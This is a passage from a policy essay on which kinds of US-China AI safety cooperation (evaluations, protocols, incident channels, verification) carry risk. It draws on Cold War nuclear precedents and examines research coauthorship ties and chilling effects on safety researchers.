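| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
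|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols and verification come out best. Evaluations are a harder case, and they are also what Bessent expects the two governments to discuss.

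If the two countries developed a test of whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, it would do little to advance AI in general, because a test measures a model without improving it. The indirect risk is that developers train their models to score well on a difficult test.

The risk of helping the rival is greater. Testers need methods for drawing out a model's best performance to find out the most it can do, and developers can use the same methods to build better models. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as a way of getting better answers, and some developers have since added it to their models' default instructions. Anyone trying to build a dangerous model could also use a good test score to see how close they were.

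The test could also reveal other secrets, since its questions would have to draw on specialist knowledge of dangerous pathogens. The two countries could avoid this if each wrote its own questions and kept them private. Early experiments suggest that a secure computing environment can also run a test without showing the questions to the other side. Sharing a method gives a partner little opportunity for sabotage, but letting a partner test unreleased models would give it access to those models and the systems that run them.

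With the riskiest parts removed, each country would test its own models with its own questions, and the two would agree on how to check that a test is reliable and how to report the result. Much of what the governments could safely do together on testing would therefore be setting standards rather than joint research on evaluations, which may be why Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices.

The incident channel needs the same kind of work. Public statements do not specify who will staff it or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious an incident must be before it is reported, and what information to share. Neither side would have to explain how its models work to do this. Kelly, Mishra and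 Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments also need to get used to talking before they have to use such a channel.

Bucknall and colleagues rated risks but did not try to assess benefits. Protocols are low in risk because they contain what both sides already know, and for the same reason they may add the least to safety. A method for detecting dangerous abilities could be worth a moderate risk. The ratings are also expert judgements, not measurements, and none of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. Chinese experts might worry more about shared infrastructure or inspections of data centres.

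Sheehan weighs benefits against risks. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even a rival to adopt it. But researchers seldom know these numbers before they do the work. A safety technique that adds almost nothing to a model's abilities could also put a powerful model into wider use sooner, since a company may release the model only once it stops producing dangerous answers.

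There is little evidence on how much AI capability has leaked through joint safety papers. Most AI researchers publish their results, so a Chinese laboratory can use an American safety method without a coauthor in America. A collaborator also learns things the paper leaves out, such as which experiments failed and how to run the training, and these could help a rival. But if the American agencies are right about distillation, Chinese companies already have a much more direct way to learn from American models.

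Cross-border work by leading companies has also benefited both countries. American investment helped build the Chinese technology industry. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory invented deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks and were adopted by developers around the world. Sheehan expects some future advances in AI safety to come from China, and a ban on joint work would make it harder for Americans to learn of them early.

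### Agreements between countries with few joint papers

The United States and the Soviet Union made several agreements on nuclear weapons even though their scientists had far less everyday contact than American and Chinese scientists have now. The best-known meetings were the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Scientists from both blocs discussed test bans and arms control there in private and took ideas home to their governments. It is hard to show that any treaty depended on these talks, because officials were negotiating over the same questions. Pugwash is a closer precedent for today's expert dialogues than for joint papers, since its participants met to discuss policy rather than do research together.

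Some useful technical cooperation has required no joint research. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that it could do so because both sides gained from preventing an accidental explosion and the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapon secrets. AI safety methods that are as easy to separate from the rest of a model may be rare.

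The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons in 1974, but it did not enter into force until 1990, partly because Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, which helped settle how to verify the limit. The treaty was signed without joint technical work but took effect only after some had been done.

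By the same logic, a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons needs no shared research, because neither side can check whether the other keeps it. A limit on the size of AI training runs would need a way to measure them that both sides trusted. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals should develop such methods together from an early stage. They suggest publishing the software and paying outsiders to find flaws, so that neither side can hide a way to cheat.

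Agreements between governments can also lead to research ties. The United States and China had almost no joint papers when they signed their 1979 science agreement, and the growth came afterwards. Coauthorship was not a precondition for the agreement, which probably produced much of the later coauthorship.

### Coauthorship as a forecast

Gallo and colleagues warn that the division of AI research into two poles could threaten global regulation. They use papers and citations to test for this division, but they do not test whether countries with weaker research ties reach fewer agreements, so the threat to regulation is still a hypothesis.

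A forecast of government cooperation based on the number of coauthors could be wrong, as Britain and China show. Since 2017, China has been a larger source of coauthors for American safety researchers than Britain has, so one would have expected the American government to test AI models with China before it did so with Britain. Instead, the American and British safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The size-adjusted measure used by Gallo and colleagues fits this outcome better, because British research moved closer to American research over the period while Chinese research moved away. But the United States and Britain are also close allies, which could explain both the research ties and the joint test.

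Gallo and colleagues hope that countries tied to both the United States and China will help keep AI rules compatible. So far, other countries have hosted the successful meetings. Britain, which had been moving away from China in AI research, hosted the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where China signed the declaration. Singapore, which had been moving away from the United States, hosted the conference behind the Singapore Consensus. France was tied to both, but the United States refused to sign the declaration at the summit France hosted in 2025. Three meetings are weak evidence, and the change of American president between the first and the last matters more than the choice of host.

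A better test would follow many pairs of countries over twenty years, measure each pair's research ties relative to chance, and determine whether pairs whose ties strengthened later made more agreements about AI than other pairs. It would need to adjust for alliances and trade, and it should also check whether the agreements came before the ties, as in 1979. Even a clear result would apply only loosely to the United States and China, because most of the data would come from pairs that are not rivals.

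### What chilling effects would mean for safety researchers

American life scientists with Chinese coauthors lost about a tenth of their citations, but that loss would not carry over to safety researchers. Most of the pressure on life scientists came through federal grants, while private foundations pay for much of the dialogue on AI safety, and safety researchers at companies don't need federal grants. Safety researchers at universities often do, and a law like the failed SAFE Research Act would put them in much the same position as the life scientists.

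Ties in a small field are also more vulnerable to individual decisions. In a field with tens of thousands of scientists, a 10% drop in contact is a modest loss spread over many laboratories. If 11 groups write much of China's research on frontier safety, an American department that stops working with two or three of them could lose most of its connection to that research.

Which researchers withdraw also matters. In Lee and Li's survey, scientists of Chinese descent were the most likely to have cut back contact with partners in China. They may also be best able to follow Chinese research, as American chemists with Chinese names seem to be. If the same holds in AI safety, fear among researchers of Chinese descent would leave Americans knowing less about Chinese precautions, and Sheehan thinks such ignorance makes a race more dangerous. The Chinese side, in turn, is concerned about whether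 the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, according to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in ThePrint, an Indian news site.

A chilling effect among researchers would not necessarily stop the expert dialogues. Brookings and Tsinghua began theirs in October 2019, almost a year into the China Initiative, and continued it past the programme's end. The participants are mostly established figures invited by well-known institutions, and they have more protection than a doctoral student on a visa who is deciding whether to email a laboratory in Beijing. The dialogues could therefore seem unaffected for years while fewer young researchers made the contacts they would need to replace the current participants. Organisers could watch for this by publishing participants' ages and the reasons people give for declining invitations.
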